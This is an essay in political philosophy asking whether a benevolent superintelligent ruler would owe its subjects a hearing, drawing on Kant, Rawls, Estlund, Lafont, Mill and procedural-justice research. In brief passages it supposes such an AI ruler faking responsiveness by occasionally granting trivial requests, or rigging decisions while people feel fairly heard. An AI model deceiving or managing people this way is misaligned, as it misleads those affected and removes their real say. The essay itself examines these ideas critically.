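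Governments are harder to justify in this way, because they tell people what to do all things considered, which takes moral expertise. Someone who can't make shoes can still judge a shoemaker by whether the shoes fit, but people can judge someone's moral record only by their own moral views. Viehoff concludes that people who disagree about morality will recognise different experts, so no single expert will have authority over them all.

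His demand that people be better at recognising experts than at judging the questions themselves seems too strong. Suppose a woman judges moral questions correctly 70% of the time and a real expert does so 95% of the time. If false experts were always wrong, she would have to pick the real one at least 74% of the time for obeying to make her right more often. But if false experts are right 60% of the time, she only has to pick the real one 29% of the time. The point about disagreement is harder to answer. Everybody might trust a superintelligence about dams, while people who rejected its view of future generations looked elsewhere for moral guidance.

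Viehoff grants that his argument depends on facts about societies like ours. He also allows that if an office has authority for some other reason, such as people's need to coordinate, people are better off with a more reliable person in it, even if they can't tell that she is more reliable. A superintelligence might therefore be the right choice for ruler if the office got its authority from something other than the superintelligence's intelligence, such as consent, which is the traditional proposal.

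### What a whole people could agree to

Kant thought that a lawful state rests on an agreement of the whole people, but he did not think any people had ever made one. In *Theory and Practice* he called the original contract an idea of reason, which obliges legislators to make only laws that the united will of a whole people could have produced. A law that made one class hereditary rulers would fail this possible-consent test, because a whole people could not agree to it. But a law is just if the people could agree to it, even if they would probably refuse when asked.

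A whole people could agree to let the state flood valleys if it compensated every household in full and applied the same rules everywhere, but not if it exempted the valleys where noblemen live. Kant held that a legislator can test whether a whole people could agree to a law without waiting for experience, so the ruler need not ask anybody. A superintelligence would presumably apply this test more accurately than a human ruler such as Frederick William II, and could check every law in the country in an afternoon.

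Kant's argument for public criticism is hard to use against a superintelligent ruler. He defended the freedom of the pen because subjects may notice an injustice, but by his test a law is just if they could agree to it, even if they refuse. Their reasons for refusing matter only if they show that agreement was impossible, and the ruler could see that for itself.

Elsewhere in the same essay, however, Kant wrote that one individual's will cannot legislate for a commonwealth, because the only person someone can be sure of not wronging is himself. Public law therefore needs the will of the entire people. He gave the vote to men who were their own masters, and held that everyone must first have agreed to accept majority decisions. If he had required actual votes, a ruler would have had no right to legislate alone, however well it applied the test. But he allowed a head of state to legislate as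 if the people had consented, which replaced their judgment with the ruler's.

The test might still limit how long the ruler could stay in office. Kant held that no people could bind its descendants for ever to a fixed religious creed, since that would prevent them from correcting mistakes and making progress. A law that permanently handed all public decisions to a superintelligence seems open to the same objection. The ruler could reply that it would correct mistakes sooner than the descendants would, but Kant was defending people's progress in their own understanding, which a ruler can't make on their behalf.

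### Agreement that nobody has made

The American philosopher John Rawls proposed that just principles are those people would choose if they didn't know their own talents and tastes. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". He imagines two people who discover in the middle of a poker hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he is winning. The first can tell him that he would have agreed to abandon it if they had discussed the possibility before the game. This is only a way of saying that the rule is fair, and the imaginary agreement doesn't make it fairer. Imaginary agreements can also be poor evidence of what is fair. A man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned its value, doesn't have to sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

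Kant's test survives this objection, because he used the contract to detect unjust laws, not to claim that anyone had signed it. But if the test only detects injustice, it can't substitute for consent, which changes what people may do to one another. When the woman in the valley sells her house for £400,000, the buyer gains a right to move in, which nobody gains merely because the ruler knows she would accept that price.

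Estlund explains why prediction isn't enough, in a reply to the English philosopher John Locke, who thought that people consent to a government by enjoying its benefits. The point of requiring consent is to let people decide whether to come under an authority. They would lose that control if they could consent without realising it, or if the ruler could consent for them by predicting what they would say. Objecting and authorising are also things people have to do. A juror who keeps her doubts to herself has not objected, and a candidate everybody intends to elect doesn't hold office until they vote.

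Predicting that someone would consent sometimes justifies acting without asking. Dworkin allows that a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may rely on good evidence that he would accept a transfusion. If the patient were awake, the doctor would wrong him by going ahead without asking, even after predicting his answer correctly. A ruler with accurate simulations of everyone in the valley can still ask the residents, so it doesn't usually have the excuse of the doctor whose patient is unconscious. It would have that excuse if an old dam were about to burst and there were no time to ask.

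Revel and Pénigaud likewise warn against using AI estimates of a public's judgment to make binding decisions or to justify decisions afterwards. If the residents accept the reservoir in 980 of 1,000 simulated discussions, the ruler has learned that they would probably agree, but it still doesn't have their agreement.

Cynthia Stark's *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000), as summarised on PhilArchive, argues that imaginary agreement can make political power legitimate but can't oblige anyone to obey. On Stark's view, the ruler might be entitled to move the woman out even though its order gave her no duty to leave.

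Real consent would not require the ruler to heed argument either, because people can consent without giving reasons. If everyone in the country had freely signed a contract accepting the ruler's decisions, the ruler might have authority over all of them without ever reading their arguments.

### What the ruler would owe its critics

Philosophers who don't base legitimacy on actual consent disagree about how much the ruler would have to engage with its subjects' arguments. Joseph Raz requires the least. On his "service conception" of authority, as Kirby (2017) describes it in *The Service Conception*, a ruler has authority over people if they would better follow the reasons they already have by obeying its orders than by judging for themselves. The ruler must base its orders on those reasons. Getting the matter right must also be more important than deciding for oneself, which would exclude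 the choice of whom to marry. At most, consent can give authority to a ruler that nearly meets these conditions.

A superintelligence could meet these conditions without hearing from its subjects. But Raz also wrote that authorities "must be knowable", and Kirby argues that this conflicts with other parts of Raz's work. If subjects need reliable beliefs about the ruler's merits, a ruler whose record they couldn't judge would have no authority, however good that record was. A superintelligence would then at least have to answer their questions in ways they could check. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, objects more broadly that the soundness of democratic decisions can't fully explain their authority.

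According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, Rawls held that political power needs justifying because it is always coercive. For a government to be legitimate, he thought, it must follow a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and must justify itself with reasons they can follow. This requires the ruler to give arguments, but not to learn from anyone's reply. Philosophers in this tradition think that free speech and democracy meet this standard and that illiberal institutions don't, so public argument would probably get its influence through the constitution.

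For Habermas, legitimate law has to come from discussion among free and equal citizens. Rost points out that Habermas tests the process behind the law, whereas Rawls tests the content of a justification. A ruler that wrote perfect laws alone and explained them perfectly would still fail Habermas's test. Rost adds that a superintelligence doesn't take part in human communication. That seems overstated, since people argue with AI systems every day, but it is hard to see how a participant with the final say could be the others' equal.

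Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on public equality. As Rost describes it, public equality requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways that those people can recognise. A ruler that silently gave everyone's interests equal weight would not meet this requirement, because nobody could tell. It might come closer if it visibly gave everyone an equal hearing and answered them in terms they could understand. Public equality therefore gives people a claim to equal consideration, but doesn't guarantee that any particular argument could change the ruler's decision.

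Lafont (2020) makes the most explicit demands, arguing in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* that people with power owe a justification to everyone they coerce, however incompetent, and must answer the views those people actually hold, however wrong-headed. In Lafont's example, a mother who forbids her son to text while driving should answer his objections even if she is certain he is wrong, so that he can come to accept the rule himself. She must also risk losing the argument, as she might if she had forbidden him to eat a vegan diet.

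A superintelligence might be able to avoid Lafont's objection to "blind" deference, which means deferring to people without any reason to expect them to decide as one would after informed reflection. If the ruler could show that it accurately simulated each subject's informed reflection and followed the result, deferring to it would not be blind. Lafont could reply that people would then agree with the ruler's decisions but have no control over them. She argues that citizens who authorise a dictator don't live in a democracy, even if they can change their minds later. And if informed residents would still disagree about the reservoir, the ruler could follow only some of them.

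| Philosopher | Must subjects be able to argue? | Must the ruler answer? | Must argument be able to change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raz | No | Perhaps, so that they can judge its record | No |
| Rawls | Probably, under any acceptable constitution | It must give reasons they can follow | Only as the constitution provides |
| Habermas | Yes, and some of them must do so | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano | Probably, on visibly equal terms | Probably | Not any particular argument |
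| Lafont | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is the better argument |

### The right of a child to be heard

People can have a right to be heard by someone who understands far more than they do. This matters because a ruler might object that Habermas, Christiano and Lafont are describing relations between equals, and that its subjects are not its equals in understanding. Article 12 of the 1989 United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child gives every child capable of forming views the right to express them freely in all matters affecting the child. Adults must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. The child must also have an opportunity to be heard in legal and administrative proceedings, directly or through a representative.

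A judge who must decide where an eight-year-old will live after her parents separate knows much more than she does about the law and about how children fare in such cases. He doesn't have to do what she asks, but he has to let her speak and give her view due weight, which means heeding it. Article 12 makes no exception for a judge who already knows from a psychologist's report exactly what she will say. Informing the judge is surely one purpose of the right, but the girl has it even if she tells him nothing new.

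The comparison helps less in deciding how much weight her view should get. If the ruler measured maturity against itself, it might give every adult's view a weight close to zero. It would be fairer to ask whether someone understands a matter well enough to form a view of it, as most adults would on most questions. Adults should still hesitate to claim a child's right, because Kant called a government that treated its subjects as children the "greatest conceivable despotism". The girl will one day decide for herself where to live, but the ruler would always regard its subjects as children.

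### If the ruler has already heard it

Suppose the ruler gives the woman in the valley a hearing before it evicts her. If nothing she says can change the decision, the hearing is only a ceremony, which seems unable to give the ruler a right it didn't already have. If she can change the decision, she will sometimes change it for the worse, since the ruler was more likely than she was to be right, and a benevolent ruler doesn't want to make worse decisions for its subjects.

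The ruler could easily escape part of this dilemma by changing the plan only when her argument gave it a good enough reason. By Good's theorem, its decisions should not then get worse on average. Similarly, an appeal court that upholds 999 verdicts out of 1,000 would still have ruled for the losers if they had had a better case, which is close to what Lafont requires of the powerful.

But the ruler may have considered everything the woman could say before she arrived. Her reasons would then already have had their full effect on the decision, and her making the argument would not change it. For her appeal to make a difference, the ruler would have to give her argument more weight than it deserves as evidence, which could make the decision worse.

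A ruler that let public argument decide some questions might lose little. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions a year, and the best plan in each case is worth 100. It adopts a rule that if people still favour another plan after an open debate, it will choose theirs, provided this loses no more than 3. If people favour another plan 200 times, and 150 of those plans are within the limit and lose 1.5 on average, the total loss is 225 out of 100,000, or about 0.2%. Public debate would settle 150 decisions a year, and the expected loss could never exceed 3%, however foolish the public was. The ruler can therefore give people's arguments more weight than they merit as evidence, but it would need a reason to accept the loss.

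### Reasons to pay

The ruler's reason to heed public argument would have to be a moral one. Suppose two sisters inherit a house, and one is an estate agent who knows exactly what to do with it. Even if she has nothing to learn from her sister, she still owes her a say, because the house belongs to both of them. The people of the valley can likewise argue that the country belongs to them, and that the ruler proposes to use force against them.

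This supports giving people influence, but a vote or even a lottery would do that without any argument. Estlund points out that deciding laws by tossing a coin would be perfectly fair, since everyone would have the same zero chance of affecting the result, yet hardly anyone would accept it. He infers that people want a say partly because they expect their views to be more intelligent than a coin toss. If he is right, influence should come through reasons, which favours argument over a bare vote but also lets the ruler reply that its own reasons are better.

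Estlund answers with the example of a jury. A jury's verdict binds people partly because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth, but it binds them even when it is wrong. A detective who is right more often than juries still may not lock up a man a jury has acquitted. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people in the same way. A citizen may owe a somewhat unjust tax if her objections were "aired and answered" in a process that tends to find good answers, even if the answers in her case were poor.

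But Estlund's defence of democracy might eventually help the ruler. He argues that if a person is wrong to refuse someone's authority, she can be bound by it as if she had accepted it. For example, if a neighbour has helped her a lot and it would be wrong to refuse to help clean his garage under his direction, she has to follow his instructions even if she refuses. Estlund calls this "normative consent", and thinks people would be wrong to refuse a democratic system that served justice better than any other system acceptable to all qualified points of view. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that such consent, if it worked at all, would bind people to expert procedures instead, because those solve the moral problems better. Some citizens could still reject expert rule from a qualified point of view, but perhaps not for ever, since a century of excellent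 decisions might leave them fewer reasonable grounds for doubting the ruler.

A different solution is to reserve some decisions for people. Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than getting it right, which gives a reason to do this. The ruler could design the dam and let the residents decide where to build their new village and what to do with the churchyard. The residents would then be arguing with people about as clever as themselves, and their arguments would have their full effect.

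Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, proposes that a country's public help write a constitution of general principles through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers there would have to use it when training advanced AI. He hopes this would make AI's power more open to public criticism and root it in a particular political community. But he grants that clear principles do little to explain individual decisions, and a superintelligent ruler would make a great many of those.

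Someone must also decide which matters to reserve for people. If the ruler decides, people control only what it leaves them. If people decide, the ruler no longer has the final say over everything. Rost expects constant pressure to hand more matters over to the ruler, because it could do each remaining task better.

People could instead have a veto over the ruler's plans. In the off-switch example, a veto would reduce what a ruler that was 99.9% sure of its plan could expect to achieve by about 5%, and the loss would be greater where things were already bad. Estlund warns that giving every individual a veto favours the status quo even when it is unjust. One landlord could use it to keep his tenants in damp houses. A veto also doesn't require anyone to give a reason. A right to delay a plan for a year, while the ruler publishes replies to its critics, would guarantee them an answer with a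 smaller loss. But if the ruler never changed its plans at the end of the year, the delay would only prolong a formality.

### Whether only good decisions count

Instrumentalists about legitimacy think the ruler should not make any of these sacrifices. In their view, the right to rule depends only on the quality of the decisions, so a ruler needs its subjects' arguments only when they improve those decisions. Trejo-Mathys observes in *Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Authority and Legitimacy* that anyone who defends democracy because it tends to find the right answers has to consider whether something else would find them more often. *Political Authority and Expertise* notes that robust enough expertise is often missing on complex political questions. That is a good objection to rule by human experts, but it may apply to a superintelligence only on moral questions.

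The economist Bryan Caplan made an instrumentalist reply to Estlund in a 2006 debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound. In *The Bossy Majority* he pointed out that majorities often want to boss people around, and that economists who stopped a majority from imposing a tariff would mostly be protecting consumers from it. He thought that if bossing people because one knows better is arrogant, doing it without knowing better is more arrogant. Estlund agreed, in *On Bosses*, that majorities boss people too, and said he had never denied that some bosses are legitimate. He denied only that "because I know best" was a satisfactory answer to what makes someone boss. Caplan replied, in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, that this answer seemed a lot more satisfactory than "because there are more of us".

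Caplan's point about bossy majorities applies to heeding public argument as well as to voting. Suppose the woman and her neighbours argue so well in public that the ruler gives their case extra weight and floods the next valley instead. The families there would lose their homes to a plan the ruler thought worse. They could fairly ask why arguing well gave the people of the first valley authority over them.

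Requiring the ruler to heed public argument could also lead to deaths. If the ruler's policies save a million people a year and the requirement reduces that benefit by 0.2%, 2,000 people a year might die so that other people's arguments could count. Few defenders of public argument would accept that. They could limit the requirement to decisions about money, convenience or taste, and it would still apply to a great many decisions.

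Instrumentalists have to explain why the detective may not lock up the acquitted man. They can say that detectives make mistakes and abuse their power, so a rule against overriding juries has better results. This explanation fails for a detective who never does either. Some people would let her imprison the man, since he is guilty. Others would say that he still has a complaint, because nobody gave her the right to try him again. The example shows that instrumentalism isn't obviously true, though it doesn't settle the dispute. A benevolent ruler should therefore take account of the chance that instrumentalism is false.

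Suppose the ruler is 90% sure of instrumentalism, and thinks that if it is false, disregarding people's arguments does them a wrong as serious as a loss of 20. The expected wrong is then 2 per decision, which is more than the average loss of 1.5 from heeding them. If the ruler can compare wrongs and losses on one scale, it should therefore heed them. If further thought made it 95% sure, the expected wrong would fall to 1, and it should stop heeding them.

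## What discussion is worth when it cannot change the decision

Suppose the ruler stops heeding argument but still lets everyone publish. The woman in the valley writes her pamphlet and her neighbours answer it. The ruler reads it all and still builds the reservoir as planned. A cynic could say that her freedom to publish is only a consolation to keep her calm while she prepares to move.

The cynic claims that having her say would make her feel better about the decision, an effect psychologists have studied since the 1970s, but would do nothing else for her. Whether that is true depends on what people gain from arguing with one another.

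### Speaking when it is too late

Psychologists use "voice" to mean the chance to state one's view to whoever is deciding, whether or not it affects the outcome. *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, 1990) reports the best-known test of voice that comes too late to affect the decision. An experimenter set students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the target was final, some only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as the fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke did.

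If people valued voice only as a way to get what they want, late voice should have made no difference. Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler argue that it mattered because an authority that asks for people's views treats them as full members of the group. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, reviews extensive evidence that people also value voice outside the laboratory. In the 1980s New Jersey tried to relieve its courts by sending car accident claims of up to $15,000 to a quick, informal hearing. Cases took longer, because people who would have settled privately chose the hearing instead. Private settlements fell from 92% to 45%. In surveys, the litigants rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning.

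People may value speaking after a decision partly out of false hope. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, point out that such speakers often think they might still change the decision. In one of their own experiments, 129 students listed uses for a cardboard box, knowing that the more creative half would win $5 each. Some then explained in writing why their ideas were creative, while others wrote about their home towns. The students who had argued their case were more confident of winning, although the number of prizes had not changed. Across two experiments, this confidence partly explained why people who had argued their case thought the contest was fairer.

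If everyone knew that the ruler never changed its mind, the false hope would disappear. The sense of standing might survive, but two findings in MacCoun's review suggest that it would be weaker. Voice matters less to people when they already know whether they can trust an authority, so a hearing would prove little if nobody doubted the ruler's benevolence. Fair treatment also usually matters less when the authority comes from outside people's own group, and many people would not regard an AI as one of them.

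### When people notice that nobody is listening

Having a say can also make people angrier. In experiments in the late 1970s, the psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues found that people who had a say and still got a poor result were sometimes less satisfied than people who had no say at all. This "frustration effect" appeared when people learned that others also thought the result unfair. In a public argument they would often learn this, because the woman in the valley would read her neighbours' pamphlets as well as write her own.

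Employees have a similar experience when a manager asks for their opinions with no intention of using them, which researchers call "pseudo voice". In a survey of 137 employees at a Dutch healthcare organisation, those who reported more chances to give their views also reported speaking up more, but this link was weaker among those who thought their managers disregarded their views. Employees who spoke up less also reported more conflict with their colleagues, though the survey can't show which came first. The 14 managers who replied reported disregarding their staff's views slightly more than the staff thought they did, so some pseudo voice seems to go unnoticed.

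A superintelligent ruler could hide it far better than those managers did, at least from any one person. If the woman makes one serious argument a year for 50 years and none succeeds, she still can't rule out a success rate of about 6%. (When *n* attempts have all failed, the success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.) But if a newspaper counts 10,000 arguments from across the country and none succeeded, the rate is probably below 0.03%. The ruler could avoid a count of zero by occasionally moving a footpath to please a pamphleteer, but it would then be deceiving its subjects.

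A ruler that honestly weighed every argument might do as badly in the newspaper's count as one that ignored them all, and its subjects could then resent it just as much. It might avoid some of that resentment by publishing how it had handled each argument, including any points it had already considered.

These studies are a weak basis for predicting how people would feel after decades of such rule. Most of the experiments lasted about an hour and had a few dollars at stake, and participants then went home to lives in which other decisions went their way. The field evidence is better, since it covers litigants, taxpayers and people stopped by the police, but courts sometimes rule for the person who argues. Nobody has studied people who spend their lives addressing an authority that never changes course because of what they say. The frustration effect and the Dutch survey are reasons to expect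 the comfort to wear off. But people are good at accepting what they can't change, and children who grew up under the ruler might never expect a pamphlet to change a decision.

### Feeling fairly treated

MacCoun describes an American case in which the lawyers negotiated a settlement while their clients were absent. One lawyer worried that his client would refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then accepted the settlement. Any comfort she took from this, even if it lasted, would not show that anyone had treated her fairly.

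She could at least have refused, but the woman in the valley can't, so a hearing like that would feel to her like a trial without giving her any power over the decision. MacCoun compares such uses of procedure to "cooling the mark out", a practice of confidence tricksters that the sociologist Erving Goffman described in 1952. After the gang has taken the victim's money, one member stays behind to help him accept his loss and go home quietly.

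An experiment reported in *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap between feeling and fact. In it, 181 Americans voted on three proposals about work, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Before voting, about half talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. About half, chosen separately, saw a chart of other participants' likely positions and could listen to recordings of them explaining their experiences. Everyone then learned that all three decisions had gone against them.

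| What people reported | Effect of seeing and hearing others | Effect of the AI interview |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | +0.77 | no clear effect |
| Trust in the process | +0.71 | no clear effect |
| Having learned about the topics | +0.93 | +0.47 |
| Feeling heard | +0.29 | +0.51 |

The effects are in standard deviations, so +0.71 is fairly large. The interview resembles what a superintelligent ruler could offer every subject, an attentive private conversation of any length. It made people feel heard but raised their trust little. It even seemed to reduce the trust they gained from the chart, perhaps because people who had put more into the process took defeat harder. One interviewee said that when a decision went her way "they must have listened", and that otherwise she wouldn't feel heard.

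The decisions were not real, and the researchers had arranged for every participant to lose. They had also selected the people on each chart so that most seemed to disagree with whoever was looking at it. The chart therefore raised people's trust in a result that was fixed. A few participants suspected this, but one who had wondered whether the percentages were real concluded that they were because he found his own recording among the others. This was a harmless way to study how losers react, but a ruler could rig real decisions in the same way, and people's ratings of how fair those decisions were would not reveal the rigging.

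MacCoun suggests a better test, comparing what people believe about a procedure with how it actually produces its results. An honest ruler would pass if it told the woman at the start that her hearing could not change the plan. The hearing might still be worth holding. A surgeon who has to amputate a leg can let the patient talk about it for as long as he likes, which is kind even though it won't save the leg. But if people have a moral right to be heard, and not just a wish to be, kindness doesn't satisfy that right.

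### Whether people would accept decisions by AI

Surveys suggest that many people would not want today's AI to have the last word. In July 2026, researchers asked 5,154 American adults about decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI in these decisions at all. More would accept AI that assisted without making the final call, with 34% allowing this for hiring and 26% for parole.

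People might answer differently about an AI they knew to be better than any human. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 Americans to suppose this was true of an AI that reads medical scans. Only 3% would then rely on the AI alone, while 14% would rely on a human alone and 81% wanted both. Respondents may have distrusted the proof, or reasonably guessed that two readers catch more than one does. Wanting both could also be a mistake, since in the experiments on people working with AI, adding a person to an AI that outperformed them usually made the results worse.

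Europeans have given similar answers. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2020 German experiment in which people considered AI in public administration more legitimate when it supported human officials than when it replaced them. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of representative samples of the Swiss public in early 2022 and in summer 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% in the first survey to 26% in the second.

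Other surveys are more favorable to AI. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government and Social Media* (2026) reports that almost 40% of respondents would trust an AI more than a person to weigh their interests fairly in a decision affecting daily life, while about 31% preferred a person. In Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, 41% of likely American voters aged 18 to 39 supported taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI control of the majority of public policy, while 49% opposed it. The Heartland Institute, a free-market campaign group, sponsored the poll. The question also invited people to compare an imaginary AI with politicians they already knew, which must have raised support for the AI.

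These surveys show that many people want human control, or at least a human somewhere in the process, but none included a question about public argument. A person who wants a human to sign off on parole decisions may not mind if that human ignores public argument about them. The answers also don't show whether people would accept an AI that decided alone but heeded them, or whether they would prefer it to a human official who ignored them.

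### Growing up under a wise guardian

The cynic's second claim was that discussion would only comfort people. Kant thought it could also help them grow out of immaturity, and of the purposes he gave discussion, this one has the least to do with the ruler. He blamed people's immaturity mostly on laziness and cowardice. "It is so comfortable to be a minor," he wrote, when a book can think for you, a pastor can be your conscience and a physician can choose your diet. He added that guardians warn people that walking alone is dangerous, though people would learn to do it after a few falls.

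A superintelligent ruler would be a better book, pastor and physician than any that Kant knew, and would charge nothing. Its warnings against ignoring it would also be more accurate, because people who ignored it really would make worse decisions. A farmer who looked into the ruler's record on dams and decided to rely on it would have used her own understanding, so not everyone who trusted the ruler would be immature. But she could lose the ability to judge for herself through lack of practice, as people forget a language they never speak. Arguing with her neighbours would give her that practice, whatever the ruler did.

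Kant, however, expected free thought to make people gradually more capable of acting freely and eventually to affect even the principles of government. In Pasquarè's description of the project, citizens educate themselves through public reasoning, their self-education improves their morals, and their moral progress leads to a republic. Under a permanent superintelligent ruler, the last step would be missing. The education and moral improvement would still be useful to people as parents, friends and neighbours, but Kant would probably have thought them a poor substitute for self-government.

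Pasquarè also reads Kant as criticizing governments that hinder their people's moral education and then cite the people's immaturity as a reason to refuse reform. A benevolent ruler could start the same cycle by accident. If people reasoned less carefully because the ruler ignored them, their arguments would get worse, and the ruler would have more reason to ignore them.

Discussion also helps people understand the laws they live under. Suppose the ruler forbids sheep within 200 metres of the reservoir. A shepherd who knows only the rule may keep his flock away but pour used sheep dip, which is poisonous, into a ditch that drains into the water. If he knows the rule is there to keep the water clean, he won't. Mill thought that people who never hear an opinion challenged come to hold it as a dead dogma, repeating the words with little understanding of what they mean or why they are true.

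Understanding requires argument, but the shepherd might not need other people to argue with. Mill expected fewer questions to remain in dispute as knowledge grew, and he wanted teachers to make up for the lost debate by putting the difficulties of a question to their pupils as forcefully as a real opponent would. A superintelligent ruler could do this very well by giving every shepherd a private AI tutor, which would argue that the limit should be 100 metres until the shepherd could explain why it shouldn't.

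People learn about one another more easily from discussion than from a tutor. Fulay and colleagues interviewed some of their participants afterwards. One had wanted companies to hire local people first, but reconsidered after hearing a healthcare worker describe staff shortages. More often, participants said they now understood why someone disagreed with them but still disagreed. Likewise, the recordings had no detectable effect on how much participants supported the proposals. The main benefit was that they thought their opponents more rational and more worthy of respect, which matters to people who have to go on living together after the decision. But one participant said that hearing a stranger's story was not enough to make him feel connected to her, and several wanted to talk to the others.

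### Decisions that are still theirs

Argument would still change decisions that the ruler left to people. Kant wanted kings to leave religion to their subjects. He thought a king's only role in his subjects' salvation was to stop them from forcibly preventing one another from seeking it. A superintelligent ruler could likewise let people decide many things for themselves, such as whom to marry, how to bring up a child and what a village does with its common land.

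A person might have more influence over these local matters than she ever had over national policy. Suppose 101 people in the new village vote on whether to build a hall or run a bus, and each is equally likely to choose either. One person's vote will then decide the result about 8% of the time. In an equally balanced national vote of ten million people, it would do so about once in 4,000 times, and real national votes are rarely that close. A good speech can change several votes, so it is even more likely to decide the result in the village. But the national vote affects far more people, and a say over a hall or a bus would not make up for losing a say in war and taxes.

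The ruler would still be available to give advice. If everyone in the village asked it privately whether to choose the hall or the bus, and it told them all to choose the bus, there would be nothing left to argue about at the meeting, even though the decision was still legally theirs. To preserve human argument here, the ruler might have to answer factual questions, such as what the bus would cost, but decline to say which it would choose. A benevolent ruler would find this hard if it saw the village about to make a mistake. It would have to believe that people gain enough from deciding for themselves to make up for the worse decisions.

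### Thinking when nothing depends on it

All these benefits require people to reason with some care, and they may not bother if they know nothing will come of it. Mill raised this problem in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), where he imagined a good despot, a man of "superhuman mental activity" who managed all the affairs of a passive people. Mill thought very few people enjoy thinking enough to take trouble over it when it will have no practical effect. The rest would lose interest in public affairs, or follow them as an amusement. He also considered a despot who allowed a free press. If public opinion turned against him, this despot would have to either give way, and so stop being a despot, or hold firm and come to be resented by the people.

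The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that one vote has so little chance of deciding a national election that it isn't worth most people's while to study the issues. Many voters do know very little, which supports Mill's worry. Yet some people in every democracy follow politics closely and argue about it well, though each has almost no influence alone. Knowing that they have a lot of influence together may encourage them, and the ruler's subjects would not have that encouragement.

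People can also be careful because they expect others to judge their reasoning, even when they can't influence the decision. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on people who have to justify their opinions to others. It found that people think more open-mindedly if they know in advance that their audience will be well informed, want to get things right, and have views they can't guess. The audience doesn't need any power over the subject. Historians still argue carefully about why the Roman Republic fell, though they can't change what happened, because other historians will read their work and look for errors. The people of the valley could keep up their standards in the same way, but they would have to want one another's good opinion. If everyone believed that discussing the reservoir was a waste of time, a careful pamphlet would earn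 its author no respect, and standards would slip however good each person's intentions were.

People who hope that human reasoning would survive often point to chess. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and within about ten years no human could expect to beat the best programs. People kept playing anyway. Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, and professionals now use computers to find ideas they would have missed. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, examined 5.8 million moves by professional players of the board game Go over 71 years, and found that the quality of their play improved markedly after machines overtook them. But Lee Sedol, a South Korean Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later, saying that even if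 he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

These examples are good evidence that people can keep thinking about something after machines do it better. They are weaker evidence that people would keep thinking when their thinking changes nothing, because a chess player's moves decide her game. She plays against a person of about her own strength, and the existence of a stronger program does not affect the result. Someone who argues about the reservoir under a ruler that never heeds her is more like a spectator calling out moves while two computers play, which some people enjoy, but far fewer than play chess themselves.

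Chess is a better model for the meeting about the hall and the bus, where people argue with their equals and the result depends on them. Chess players use computers to prepare for a game and to review their mistakes afterwards, but tournaments forbid them to consult one while they play. The villagers could protect their meeting in the same way. They could ask the ruler for the costs beforehand, argue and vote without it, and then find out what it would have done.
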